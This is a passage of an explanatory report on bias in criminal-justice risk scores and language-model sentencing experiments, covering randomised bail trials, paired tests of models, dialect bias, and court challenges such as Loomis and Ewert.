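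Ho also concluded that accepting the recommendations reduces reoffending. About 14% of people reoffended when both the tool and the judge favoured an alternative to jail, compared with 25.71% when the judge jailed them against the tool's advice. Jail may have made some people more likely to reoffend. But this comparison is less convincing because judges may also have correctly identified more dangerous people, perhaps from something in the file that the worksheet did not count.

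The study found different results for sex and race. Judges in Virginia had sentenced men more harshly than women, and the recommendations narrowed that gap. Auburn University's *Business Analytics and Information Systems, Faculty* (2026) describes an analysis by Ho and colleagues of more than 32,000 drug cases over 11 years, which found that men and women received comparable sentences once judges had the recommendations. This is slightly surprising, since the worksheet itself counts being male as a sign of risk. Judges may have been giving sex even more weight than the worksheet did.

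Judges sentenced Black and white offenders about equally harshly on the basis of risk scores alone. But when the tool recommended an alternative to incarceration for low-risk offenders, judges rejected it more often for Black offenders. Black offenders were 6% less likely than similar white offenders to get an alternative, and their jail terms averaged a month longer, according to Tulane University. This disparity arose when judges departed from the tool's recommendations, so an audit of the recommendations would not have found it.

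Ho suggests that judges pause and reconsider before they depart from the tool's advice. That would probably reduce careless refusals, but it could also discourage judges from departing when the tool has missed something important. Because the pause would apply to every departure, it would not by itself make the remaining ones more equal.

### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Before-and-after studies can mix the effect of a tool with the effects of whatever else changed at the time. Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, avoided this problem by running a randomised trial. The county was concerned about racial disparities in its justice system and wanted to know whether the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used bail score, would help. The score uses age and criminal history but not race or sex. It rates the risks of a missed hearing and a new crime, each from one to six, and adds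 a warning flag for violence. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation for either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the person leave without paying.

A court employee gave each case a number as it arrived, and the number determined whether the judge saw the score. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), the first analysis of the trial, found that the two resulting groups of defendants were similar.

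*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025), the latest published analysis, covers interim data on 1,891 first arrests. It measures two mistakes: releasing someone who then commits a new crime, and requiring cash bail from someone who would not have committed one. The second mistake cannot be observed directly, but randomisation lets researchers calculate the difference between the two groups.

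Suppose judges give signature bonds to 75 of 100 people in each group. Without the score, 15 of the 75 are arrested again and 60 are not. With the score, 13 are arrested again and 62 are not. Because people were assigned to the groups at random, roughly the same number in each would have stayed out of trouble if released. The judges with the score released two more of those people, so they must have required cash bail from two fewer. This comparison works without knowing the total number of such people who had to pay bail. The method assumes that defendants do not know whether the judge saw a score, since that knowledge might change their behaviour.

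In the real data, the score made no significant difference to either kind of mistake, for white or non-white arrestees. Seeing the recommendation made judges agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often, but they still went against it in about a quarter of cases. Judges required cash bail in about 25% of cases with or without the score, as calculated from the decision counts in the article's preprint (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024). The tool recommended cash bail in about 36%.

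Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated what would have happened if the tool's recommendation had automatically become the decision, using best and worst cases for people whose behaviour on release had not been observed. The tool alone would have required unnecessary cash bail substantially more often than the judge did. This result was clear for non-white arrestees but uncertain for white ones. The tool would not necessarily have widened the racial gap, because its true effects on the two groups could still be similar. But judges who overruled the tool in Dane County spared some non-white arrestees unnecessary cash bail, whereas judges who overruled the tool in Virginia denied Black offenders leniency it had recommended.

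Whether the judge or the tool does better depends partly on how bad one thinks each mistake is. The judge's decisions were clearly better for anyone who thinks an unnecessary demand for cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by a new crime. Below that ratio, the data did not show which was better. The tool was not clearly better at any ratio the researchers tried.

The trial's final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), used a longer follow-up and reached much the same conclusion. It found that judicial officers moved modestly towards the recommendations. For people who scored five out of six for new crime, officers granted signature bonds in 45% of cases when they had the score and 58% when they did not. But 28% of people in the group with the score had a new crime on record before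 their cases ended, compared with 27% in the other group. Missed hearings, days in jail and the measures of racial fairness did not differ significantly between the groups either.

The results of a trial in one county may not hold in others. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) also points out that the first analysis of the Dane County data covered only one judge, whose habits may be unusual.

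### The same score in Utah

A second trial of the Public Safety Assessment shows how much local practice matters. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses data on 9,855 people in four Utah counties, each at their first arrest during the study. Utah judges make the first bail decision from documents alone, without hearing from the defendant or any lawyer. They usually rely mainly on a paragraph or two written by the arresting officer.

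These judges were much stricter than the tool, whereas judges in Dane County were more lenient than it. The tool recommended release without cash bail in about two thirds of cases. Judges who did not see its recommendation ordered such a release in 18% of cases, and judges who did see it in 24%. This shift towards leniency was larger than any in the Dane County results, perhaps because these judges knew so little about the person that the score gave them more new information.

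The tool also separated people by risk to some extent. Among people whom judges released without seeing the score, 9.8% of those the tool would have released were arrested for a new crime within two years, compared with 17.4% of those it would not have released. These figures leave out anyone whom judges did not release, so selective labels may distort them.

The tool's additional releases would narrow the racial gap only if enough of them went to non-white people, who made up 55% of the Utah sample. The comparison with Wisconsin shows that the same score can push one court towards cash bail and another away from it. The effect depends on where the local formula sets its cutoff and how strict the judges already are.

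### Why the real effects were smaller

In Kleinberg and colleagues' simulation, the algorithm made every decision, but real judges could ignore the tool. Pennsylvania introduced a risk score for sentencing in 2020, and *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), based on interviews with judges and other court officials, found that judges overwhelmingly disregarded it and thought it useless.

The reasons had more to do with local practice than with a dislike of algorithms. Some counties rarely ordered the background reports that came with the score, and many judges knew little about the tool. Critics had also warned for years that it would worsen racial bias, and the state's sentencing commission had responded by changing it so much that judges saw little point in what remained. Critics in Pennsylvania kept objecting and helped make the software irrelevant, whereas Re and Solow-Niederman's concern was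 that software would placate its critics.

Judges who do read a score may have aims other than minimising reoffending. Young people reoffend more, so youth raises a defendant's risk score. Many judges instead treat youth as a reason for leniency, because they think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old who did the same thing. Stevenson and Doleac found that Virginia's judges systematically sentenced young defendants more leniently than their scores suggested, and a simulation that measures only reoffending counts each of these decisions as an error.

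Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had strictly followed Virginia's tool. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* summarises the result as a lower probability of incarceration, along with a small increase in reoffending and relatively longer sentences for young defendants. Even full adherence would therefore have involved a trade-off that many judges and voters might reject.

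Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), who reviewed research on AI and judicial decisions, report that some judges outperform the tool when they overrule it. Banning all overrides would prevent these judges' corrections as well as other judges' mistakes. The simulation could not show how to prevent only the mistakes.

The tools were cruder than the New York algorithm. In Dane County, people with high risk scores for missing hearings missed them only slightly more often than people with low scores. Danser and colleagues consider this weak prediction a likely reason for the trial's result, along with the possibility that bail has little effect on behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If so, even a perfect risk score could not have changed outcomes much, because the type of bail made no difference to how the other 95%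 behaved. The New York simulation instead compared release with jail, which prevents people from skipping hearings.

Another reason disparities fell less than the simulation suggested is that the scores in Kentucky, Virginia and Wisconsin had no rule about race. The researchers had added such a rule to the simulation, and it produced the simulation's large reduction in the Black and Hispanic share of the jail population. Even if judges had followed the three states' scores exactly, nothing in the scores' design would have reduced the racial gap.

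### Reproduction, amplification and reduction

Studies mostly found that racial disparities stayed about the same when courts used risk scores. This was the result in Virginia as a whole, in Kentucky after Stevenson allowed for regional trends, and in the Wisconsin trial. But a finding of no significant change doesn't prove that nothing changed, and the Wisconsin trial in particular was too small to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

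The evidence that risk scores widened racial disparities comes from particular places and depends on how judges used the tools. The racial gap grew in the Virginia courts that relied on the score most, and Kentucky's reform benefited Black defendants less across the state. Ho's finding that Virginia's judges refused alternatives more often for Black offenders compares Black and white offenders in courts that already had the tool, so it cannot show whether judges treated them more equally without it, though it is often cited as evidence that the tool widened the gap.

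Risk scores reduced the sex disparity in Virginia, but they reduced racial disparities only in the New York simulation. This suggests that a score can narrow a gap when it gives a characteristic less weight than judges did, or when someone designs it to. It is much less clear that courts would keep such a score. Setting different cutoffs by race invites the legal and moral objections made in the COMPAS dispute, and a score that was more lenient toward young people, as many judges would like, would predict less well.

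Re and Solow-Niederman's second premise is that decisions based on biased data repeat the bias and may make it worse. These findings support the claim that the bias is repeated better than the claim that it may get worse. But they come from courts where judges ignored much of the advice. Making the recommendations binding would have ended judges' unequal refusals to follow them in Virginia, but it would also have imposed the tool's additional demands for cash bail on people in Dane County.

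## What language models do when they decide test cases

Studies of risk scores can draw on years of court records. Courts have used language models for a much shorter time, mostly for research and drafting, so the evidence on how these models decide comes largely from experiments with invented or altered cases. A model can start each session with no memory of the last, so a researcher can give it the same file twice without the first decision affecting the second, which nobody can do with a human judge.

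### The paired test

A paired test runs the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the defendant's race, and compares the decisions. For example, a burglary file might describe the defendant as a registered city resident. The researcher asks the model for a prison sentence, then changes only "city" to "rural" and asks again in a new session. If the model gives 13 months the first time and 14 the second, the change may have caused the extra month, or the difference may be chance, since models often give different answers to identical text. Researchers therefore repeat the test with many files, or many times with one file, and average the differences.

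A paired test measures only the effect of the changed detail, so it can miss other causes of disparity between groups. If rural defendants have longer criminal records because police stop them more often, a model that gives longer sentences for longer records will sentence them more harshly. A paired test won't detect this because both versions of the file contain the same record. It can also miss a proxy. If a tester changes the defendant's stated race but not the address, the test won't detect a model's reaction to addresses. A model that passes may therefore still treat a group worse. If a model fails and the changed detail has no legal relevance, its bias is hard to excuse.

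### 1,100 Chinese judgments in 161 variations

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports paired tests of 16 language models using 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. The researchers listed 65 attributes that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total. Writing each value into each judgment gives 177,100 versions. Some attributes describe the defendant, the victim, or the time and place of the crime, and others concern procedure, such as the judge's age, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers left out cases where the law makes an attribute relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case. Their prompt told the model to act as a judge proficient in Chinese law and to return only a sentence, without reasons.

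One of the three measures was inconsistency, the share of judgments in which the sentence changed at all when an attribute changed. It averaged around 18% at the setting that makes a model's output least random. Some of those changes were probably noise, because a model may give different answers to identical text even at that setting.

Bias, the second measure, requires the changes to lean in one direction. For each attribute, Hu and colleagues fitted an equation of this form:

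ln(months + 1) = c + αx

Here c is a separate constant for each judgment, x is one for the altered version (say, a rural defendant) and zero for the reference version (an urban one), and α is the effect of the change. An α of 0.05 means the altered version gets a sentence roughly 5% longer. Because each judgment has its own constant, α comes from comparing versions of the same judgment, rather than comparing a murder with a theft.

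One value of each attribute served as the reference, which left 161 − 65 = 96 effects to estimate for every model. At a significance threshold of 10%, a model with no bias would still be expected to show nine or ten significant effects by chance. The researchers therefore calculated the probability of finding as many as they did by chance. For 20 significant effects out of 96, that probability would be well under 1%. The calculation treats the effects as independent, which is not quite right because values of the same attribute share a reference version. Of the 15 models tested at the least random setting, 14 showed significant bias overall.

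The third measure, imbalanced inaccuracy, compares the model's sentences with the real court's. Suppose a court imposed 150 months, and a model gives 100 months if the defendant is a man and 200 if she is a woman. The model is biased, but it is wrong by 50 months either way, so its inaccuracy is balanced. If it gave 150 months to a man and 200 to a woman, only the woman's sentence would be wrong, so its inaccuracy would be imbalanced. Again, 14 of the 15 models failed. *LLMS on TRIAL* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), the version of the study at the machine-learning conference ICLR, gives the same dataset size, number of models and main findings.

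Personal characteristics changed sentences more often than other attributes. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, while the victim's age had one in only a single model. The level of the court was also among the attributes with the most bias, possibly because higher courts handle more serious crimes and a model may learn to associate them with severity even when the facts are the same. Such a bias could arise even if no judge was prejudiced.

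Other biases looked more like copies of human biases. When the defendant's sex or household registration made a difference, women generally received shorter sentences and rural defendants tended to receive longer ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions, the second in Chinese courts. Chinese judgments often record these details alongside the sentence, so a model trained on them could learn the association directly. This is some of the best evidence that Re and Solow-Niederman's second premise applies to language models as well as risk scores.

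### Whether accuracy brings bias

In *LLMs on Trial*, models whose sentencing was closer to that of real courts were also more biased. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model that learns how courts sentence also learns their prejudices. If so, training a model to match past judgments more closely would make it less fair.

The evidence that more accurate models are more biased is thin. It is a correlation across a small number of models, and bias is measured by the number of significant effects, not their size. Suppose two models each add one month for rural defendants. The first gives almost the same sentence each time it is given the same file, while the second varies by 20 months. The test will easily detect the extra month in the first model but may miss it in the second. The researchers did find fewer biased attributes in the more inconsistent models, and they suspect that randomness was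 hiding the bias. If the more accurate models were also more consistent, that could explain why they appeared more biased.

None of the models was accurate. Their sentences were off by about 65 months on average, usually because they were far too harsh. A pattern among models this inaccurate may not hold for one that a court would consider using.

Most of the models were also small or medium-sized and did not use the step-by-step reasoning that is now common. A reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had about as many problems as the rest, and a model's size, release date and country of origin did not significantly affect its bias. This is mild evidence against expecting newer models to be fairer, but the sample included few of the strongest models.

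Another problem with using judgments as test cases is that a court writes its account of the facts after deciding who is guilty. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (2026) found that systems trained to predict verdicts from such accounts are substantially biased towards guilt, and proposed adding a second program that argues for the defence. This bias may help explain some of the harshness in the Chinese experiment. It matters less for the paired comparisons, since both versions of a case contain the same one-sided account.

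### Results that do not look like copying

Hu and colleagues found that changing a person's sexual orientation in a test case sometimes changed the sentence a model gave, even though Chinese judgments do not usually record sexual orientation. They conclude that a model's biases need not come from court records. Other experiments have found differences opposite to the discrimination people usually worry about.

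*Is Artificial Intelligence Fair for All?* analysed 3,236 sentencing recommendations from six language models. Heterosexual defendants received longer sentences than LGBTQ defendants on average. The gap was concentrated in scenarios where orientation was relevant to the context. Changing the orientation in these scenarios may also change the apparent motive for the crime, so part of the gap could be a response to the facts. The gap shrank but did not disappear when the prompt included general legal principles. No model mentioned orientation in its explanation, so a judge reading only the explanations would not have known that it mattered.

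*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) reports 2,304 responses to a sexual assault case from OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers varied the defendant's race and social status, the number of allegations and the delay before the victim reported the crime. The models rated White defendants as more likely to be guilty than Black defendants.

This is good evidence that models don't simply reproduce harsher treatment of Black defendants. It is weaker evidence that they don't copy people, because the human volunteers in the original experiment, which Sun and colleagues repeated, leaned the same way. However, the models gave a higher average probability of guilt than the volunteers (64% against 59%) but voted to convict in only 21% of cases, compared with 49%. They also treated quick reports as more credible, whereas delays in reporting made little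 difference to the volunteers.

A Polish experiment shows how easily researchers can conclude that a model copies real-world bias when its results don't show that. In *Bias or Justice?*, Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025) wrote an indictment for stealing a smartphone and varied the defendant's place of birth. Google's small Gemma model gave women born in Middle Eastern or African cities an average sentence of 2.4 months, compared with 4.5 months for women born in Warsaw. The gap for men was in the same direction but less certain, at 3.7 months against 5.0. The paper concludes that the models it tested replicate real-world inequalities, and cites American research showing that Black and Hispanic defendants receive harsher sentences for property crimes. Gemma's birthplace results run in the opposite direction, though they may still be unfair to people born in Warsaw.

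### What later training can change

One explanation for these results is the training that follows a model's initial training on a large body of text. Developers have people rate the model's answers, then adjust it to produce more of what the raters prefer. They also try to reduce prejudice against minorities. A model that has learned to avoid sounding hostile to a group might become lenient towards members of that group.

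*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) reports results that would fit this account. In a human benchmark, prestigious companies had to pay about three times as much as ordinary ones for the same discrimination. Four of the five models tested, including two versions of GPT-5, raised the award by a factor of only 1.6 to 2.1, and the fifth matched the human figure. People also tend to rate someone's character about 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale after learning that she has been a victim. The models raised their ratings by 0.5 to 1.9 points. Most of the models were therefore less influenced by prestige than people were, but more influenced by learning that someone was a victim. Liu ran each prompt only about ten times, so the figures for individual models are rough.

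None of these experiments compares the same model before and after the later training, which would test the explanation directly. The leniency could instead come from news, fiction and online argument in the original training text.

The best evidence that later training matters comes from a 2024 study of dialect by Hofmann and colleagues. In simulated criminal cases, models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English than speakers of Standard American English, and they recommended harsher punishments, as Sun and colleagues recount. The text did not mention race. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) points out that when the text did mention race, models trained on human ratings, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, described African Americans in positive or neutral terms, while dialect still led to negative judgments. The gap was especially wide in these newer models. Training on the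 ratings seems to have taught them how to respond when a group is named, but not how to respond to its dialect.

Later training may add to the dialect problem. *Dialect vs Demographics* cites research showing that reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during this stage, often give lower scores to text in African American English. The dialect is also rare in the original training text, at 0.18% or less of the documents in major datasets, partly because filters remove it disproportionately.

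Work from 2026 suggests that the bias persists. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked models to associate character traits with tweets that had the same meaning in the two dialects. The bias was larger when a model saw both tweets together, and larger still when a label named the dialect. The effect of the label is some evidence against the idea that later training has removed bias from responses to explicit labels. Retraining a model to treat equivalent tweets alike reduced the average gap for some traits when the model saw one tweet at a time, but the improvement was unreliable when it saw both. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, also found dialect bias in judgments about housing. They included Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and concluded that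 models react both to the race a dialect suggests and to its prestige.

These newer studies concern tweets and housing, so they don't show whether current models would still convict people more often because of their dialect. This matters because a police interview or witness statement may preserve how a person speaks. A court that checked a model only by changing the word "Black" to "white" could miss dialect bias. And if the court used the model to decide which of two witnesses was more credible, it would be relying on the kind of side-by-side comparison that made the bias worse.

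In Re and Solow-Niederman's first two premises, bias passes from legal records into decisions. A language model's bias may also come from outside the law, including from a company's choices about what its raters should reward. Correcting a court's records would not remove that bias, and a later round of training could reverse its direction without any legislature considering the matter.

### Consistency, obedience to law and bias

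Experiments that compare models with human judges tend to favour the models. Most of these experiments do not measure bias, though people often take the results as evidence that the models are less biased. Suppose the law allows a sentence of 12 to 36 months for an offence, and three models sentence citizens and foreigners who committed it in identical circumstances.

| | Citizens | Foreigners | Consistent | Within the law | Unbiased |
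|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Always 20 months | Always 24 months | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model B | Random, 12 to 36 months | Random, 12 to 36 months | No | Yes | Yes |
| Model C | Always 40 months | Always 40 months | Yes | No | Yes |

Posner and Saran's two experiments mainly tested whether language models follow the law. For *Judge AI*, they gave GPT-4o the appeal of a military commander whom a tribunal had convicted of helping others commit war crimes. An earlier decision supported the conviction in some versions and reversal in others. The defendant either was remorseful and later worked for reconciliation, or was unrepentant and mocked the tribunal. His character had no bearing on the legal question. Thirty-one US federal judges had already decided the same appeal.

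The judges upheld the conviction more often when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no significant effect on their decisions. GPT-4o upheld it more often when the precedent supported conviction, and whether the defendant was sympathetic had no significant effect. The difference was clearest when the precedent supported conviction but the defendant was sympathetic. GPT-4o upheld the conviction in all 25 runs, while the judges upheld it in 40% of cases. GPT-4o behaved much more like the law students in another version of the experiment than like the judges.

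GPT-4o did not treat the two defendants significantly differently even when it was told that sympathy influences real judges and that it should take sympathy into account. But the precedent no longer had a clear effect, and GPT-4o upheld the conviction more often. It often acknowledged the defendant's good deeds and then dismissed them. Posner and Saran suspect that models learn the "official story" of judging, in which the law determines the result. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons, so a model trained on judgments would have little chance to learn its influence. This may also explain why a model can ignore sympathy and still reproduce the Chinese courts' treatment of rural defendants, since a judgment may record where a defendant is registered but rarely records whether the judge liked him.

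The result did not hold for every model when Posner and Saran repeated the experiment with newer ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout responded to sympathy in both of its runs, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so in neither. GPT-4.1 went against the precedent at one randomness setting and followed it at another. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o may have missed the sympathetic details because it was given summaries of the longest documents. But they also report that those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

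In Posner and Saran's second experiment, the car accident case, GPT-5 gave the legally expected answer in all 200 runs, while the 61 judges did so about half the time. Gemini 3 Pro also always gave the expected answer in a further check. Sympathy for one party did not explain the judges' departures from the law, but dislike of Kansas's cap on damages might. The law called for the cap in 46% of the judges' cases, but only 31% of the judges applied it. These results do not show whether a judge should depart from a rule to compensate a badly injured woman.

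Neither experiment tested for bias by race, sex or religion. In the accident case, the sympathetic and unsympathetic versions differed in details such as whether a party was a paramedic or a drug dealer. In the war-crimes case, the sympathetic defendant was a Croat and the unsympathetic one a Serb, so the experiment could not separate the effect of nationality from that of character. Both cases had an answer that the researchers could treat as correct, which leaves little room for prejudice in a model that follows the rules. Sentencing leaves far more room, because a model could obey every rule and still, like Model A in the table, choose harsher sentences for some groups within the legal range.

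*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences given by versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with those given by 123 retired judges in two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied significantly less than the judges'. They were also closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were, which the study treats as a sign of greater accuracy.

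Scoring a model by how closely it matches the judges' average sentence makes some sense. If three judges give 36, 60 and 84 months, their average is 60. Whatever the right sentence is, 60 months is no further from it than the judges' sentences are on average, so a model that always gives 60 months is a safer choice than a judge picked at random. But an average preserves any prejudice the judges share, so a model could score perfectly while reproducing that prejudice.

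Models are not always consistent, either. In the Polish theft experiment, an older model, Mixtral, gave men sentences ranging from zero to 40 months for the same offence with the same background. Posner and Saran cite a 2025 study in which some models changed their answer to the same legal question up to half the time, even with randomness set to its minimum. GPT-5's perfect record in the accident case suggests that newer models are steadier, at least when the law is clear.

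Two models that each answer consistently can still disagree with each other. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* reports an experiment in which five AI systems advised whether to break a contract when a more profitable opportunity arose and the other party could be fully compensated. In one version, GPT-5 recommended breaking it every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The answer a litigant gets might therefore depend on which company's software the court bought, even if that software always gives the same answer.

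### Models released in 2026

The largest test of recent models is of limited use for measuring their own biases, because the models were playing assigned characters. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, act as jurors in 500 invented American criminal cases, producing 432,000 decisions. Each juror had a biography and a political leaning. One was a 28-year-old legal assistant in Chicago who had attended Black Lives Matter protests.

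Conservative jurors generally chose more severe verdicts than liberal ones. Jurors were also harsher towards defendants whose backgrounds suggested opposing politics. A statement from the defendant left the verdict unchanged about 70% to 85% of the time, and in 15 of the 20 models it made the average verdict slightly more severe. Some jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

Wu compares these patterns with research on human juries and finds many similarities. But GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, the defendants and the jurors' biographies, and a lawyer reviewed the cases and statements. The prompt set each juror's politics. The experiment therefore shows that current models can act out prejudice in either direction when a biography suggests it, but not how GPT-5.5 would treat the same defendants if a court simply asked it for a verdict.

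The instructions given to a model can change which facts affect its decisions. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to assess the war-crimes conviction as a legal scholar instead of deciding the appeal as a judge, the defendant's character made a significant difference. It had not done so under any other prompt. A paired test therefore tests a model together with its instructions, and a court that rewrites the instructions would need to run the test again.

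## Whether a person can challenge an automated decision in court

A defendant who suspects that software treated them worse because of where they were born has a much harder task than a researcher, who can run a paired test on a language model in an afternoon. The defendant has to find out that somebody used a tool, and then get access to it or to a copy they can run. Because a single case cannot show a pattern, they also need records of how the tool treated other people. Then they need a law that the tool's use breaks, and a remedy that a judge is willing to order, such as a new sentencing hearing.

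Many people cannot even begin to challenge an automated decision. Litigants in California will not learn whether the court's AI assistant is reviewing their case, and prisons are less open than courts. In *Ewert v. Canada*, a commentary on a case in which they represented an Indigenous legal organisation, Hill and Wolfe observe that outsiders glimpse this kind of prison decision only through litigation.

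### A secret formula in Wisconsin

Eric Loomis at least knew that the judge who sentenced him had seen his scores from COMPAS, a risk assessment tool. Wisconsin prosecutors accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without the owner's consent. The background report for the judge included the scores, which put him at high risk on all three of the tool's scales, and a warning that they were not meant to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor urged the judge to use them anyway. The judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when refusing probation, and imposed six years in prison followed by five of supervision.

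Loomis argued on appeal that the scores had denied him due process because he could not check Northpointe's formula, which the company treated as a trade secret, and because the scores described groups rather than him and took his sex into account. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016).

The judges answered the objection about secrecy by saying that Loomis could check what went into the formula. His report listed 21 questions with the answers on file, including 12 earlier arrests, and he was free to argue that other facts proved the score wrong. This lets a defendant correct a clerk's mistake, such as a list that shows 12 arrests when the true number is two. But if the police arrest people more readily in his neighbourhood than elsewhere, the score can be too high even when every answer is true.

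The secrecy also hindered Loomis's argument about sex. He believed that COMPAS counted being male as a sign of risk, while the state believed that it only compared each person with others of the same sex. Nobody in the courtroom could settle the question. The judges ruled without an answer, reasoning that taking sex into account makes predictions more accurate. They added that Loomis had not met his burden of showing that the sentencing judge relied on his sex.

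The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. The scores may not determine whether someone goes to prison or the severity of the sentence, and they may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely under supervision. Judges must give other reasons that support the sentence independently. Any background report with COMPAS scores must also warn the judge of the following:

- The company has kept secret how the tool weighs its inputs.
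- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have questioned whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Nobody has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's own population.
- The developers did not design it for sentencing.

The warning about minority offenders came partly from ProPublica's analysis, which had appeared only seven weeks earlier, so public criticism reached the state's highest court quickly. It is less clear how a sentencing judge can use the warning. A judge who reads that a score of eight may be too high for a Black defendant cannot tell whether the right score is seven or four.

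Loomis also had trouble showing that the score had affected his sentence. The sentencing judge had named the risk tools aloud as a reason for ruling out probation, but later said that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. Any judge can make such a statement afterwards and nobody can test it, but the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this one and concluded that the judge had given the score little or no weight.

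### Access to source code

Judges have been more willing to let software be examined when it produces evidence for a trial. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), decided by the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey, the defendant was charged with murder after a shooting in Jersey City. The DNA on a revolver was unsuitable for ordinary analysis, so prosecutors sent the laboratory data to a company whose program, TrueAllele, estimates how likely a given person is to have contributed to a mixed sample. The program linked Pickett to the gun. TrueAllele is not AI adjudication, because it supplies evidence rather than deciding cases, but its owner claimed trade secrecy, as Northpointe did.

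The appeal judges required the company to show its source code to the defence, under a court order that kept the code from competitors. They reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop rivals from stealing ideas, not to hide relevant information from someone on trial. A defendant must first show a particular need for the code, and Pickett had done so. The judges also gave weight to earlier inspections, which had found significant errors in the code of a breathalyser and of STRmix, one of TrueAllele's competitors. A DNA program that New York City had used in thousands of prosecutions turned out not to work as intended, and the city had to abandon it.

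Five years later, in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit refused a similar request about the same program. TrueAllele had calculated that the DNA mixture on a gun was 11.5 trillion times more likely if Anderson had contributed to it than if an unrelated person had. The judges thought the defence could test the program without reading its code, and they declined to allow what they called "a fishing expedition". Prosecutors had offered the defence a computer running TrueAllele and about 27,000 other DNA profiles to try on it. The defence also had the underlying algorithm and a log of changes to the code, and five other programs had given similar results.

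The disagreement matters less for a claim of bias than for DNA evidence. Loomis could have learned from the source code how much weight COMPAS gave each answer, but not whether the police had made arrests evenly. A running copy might have been more useful, because he could have changed one answer at a time and found, say, that being unemployed raised his score from six to eight. But to show that those two points were unjustified, he would still have needed the scores and later records of many other people, like those ProPublica used.

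Sentencing creates a further obstacle because the right to inspect code in New Jersey grew out of the rules on expert evidence, and in Wisconsin the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. For that reason, the court declined to consider Loomis's argument that COMPAS would fail the usual test for scientific evidence. A defendant may therefore be unable to examine software that helps set their prison term, even if they could examine software used to link them to a gun.

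Legislatures can remove this obstacle. Idaho passed a law in 2019 that opens the data behind its pretrial risk scores to public inspection, lets defendants see the calculations behind their own scores, and bars companies from citing trade secrecy to withhold this information. The law directly addresses Loomis's first complaint and gives defendants access to the tool and data on other cases, two of the things they need for a challenge. A defendant must still find an expert who can use them before the hearing.

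### A duty to check the tool in Canada

Jeffrey Ewert won his case largely because one of the laws he relied on did not require him to prove bias. Ewert is Métis, one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and had spent more than 30 years in federal prison under two life sentences. The prison service used five tools to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending, although no research had confirmed that they worked for Indigenous people.

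A Canadian statute requires the federal prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to keep its information about prisoners accurate. In *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), seven of the nine Supreme Court judges held that this duty covers the results of risk tools as well as plain facts. They found that the service had broken the law because it had long known of concerns that the tools were culturally biased and had not done feasible research into them. This was a breach whether or not any scores given to Ewert, the prisoner who brought the case, were wrong.

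All nine judges rejected Ewert's constitutional claims. To win them, he had to produce evidence of how the tools affected Indigenous prisoners. The trial record did not show that the tools overestimated these prisoners' risk, or that an overestimate had led to harsher conditions or lost opportunities for rehabilitation. In the other part of the case, which Ewert won on the same evidence about the same tools, the state had to have done the research.

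The two judges who dissented in part thought the statute requires the service to record a prisoner's age, convictions and test scores correctly, not to investigate whether the tests work. Under that reading, Ewert would have been in roughly the same position as Loomis, able to correct the entries but not to question the formula. The dissenters also thought a prisoner should challenge a particular decision instead of asking for a general declaration. The majority replied that the grievance process had not been effective for Ewert and that he should not have to start it again.

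Ewert obtained a declaration that the service had failed in its duty. The declaration did not by itself change his security level or bring him closer to parole, but it was more than Loomis got, and other Indigenous prisoners can rely on it.

### Robodebt and Horizon

When the affected person carries the burden of proof, even a simple error can go uncorrected for years. The two best-known examples are Australia's Robodebt scheme, which did arithmetic on tax records, and the British Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, neither of which involved machine learning.

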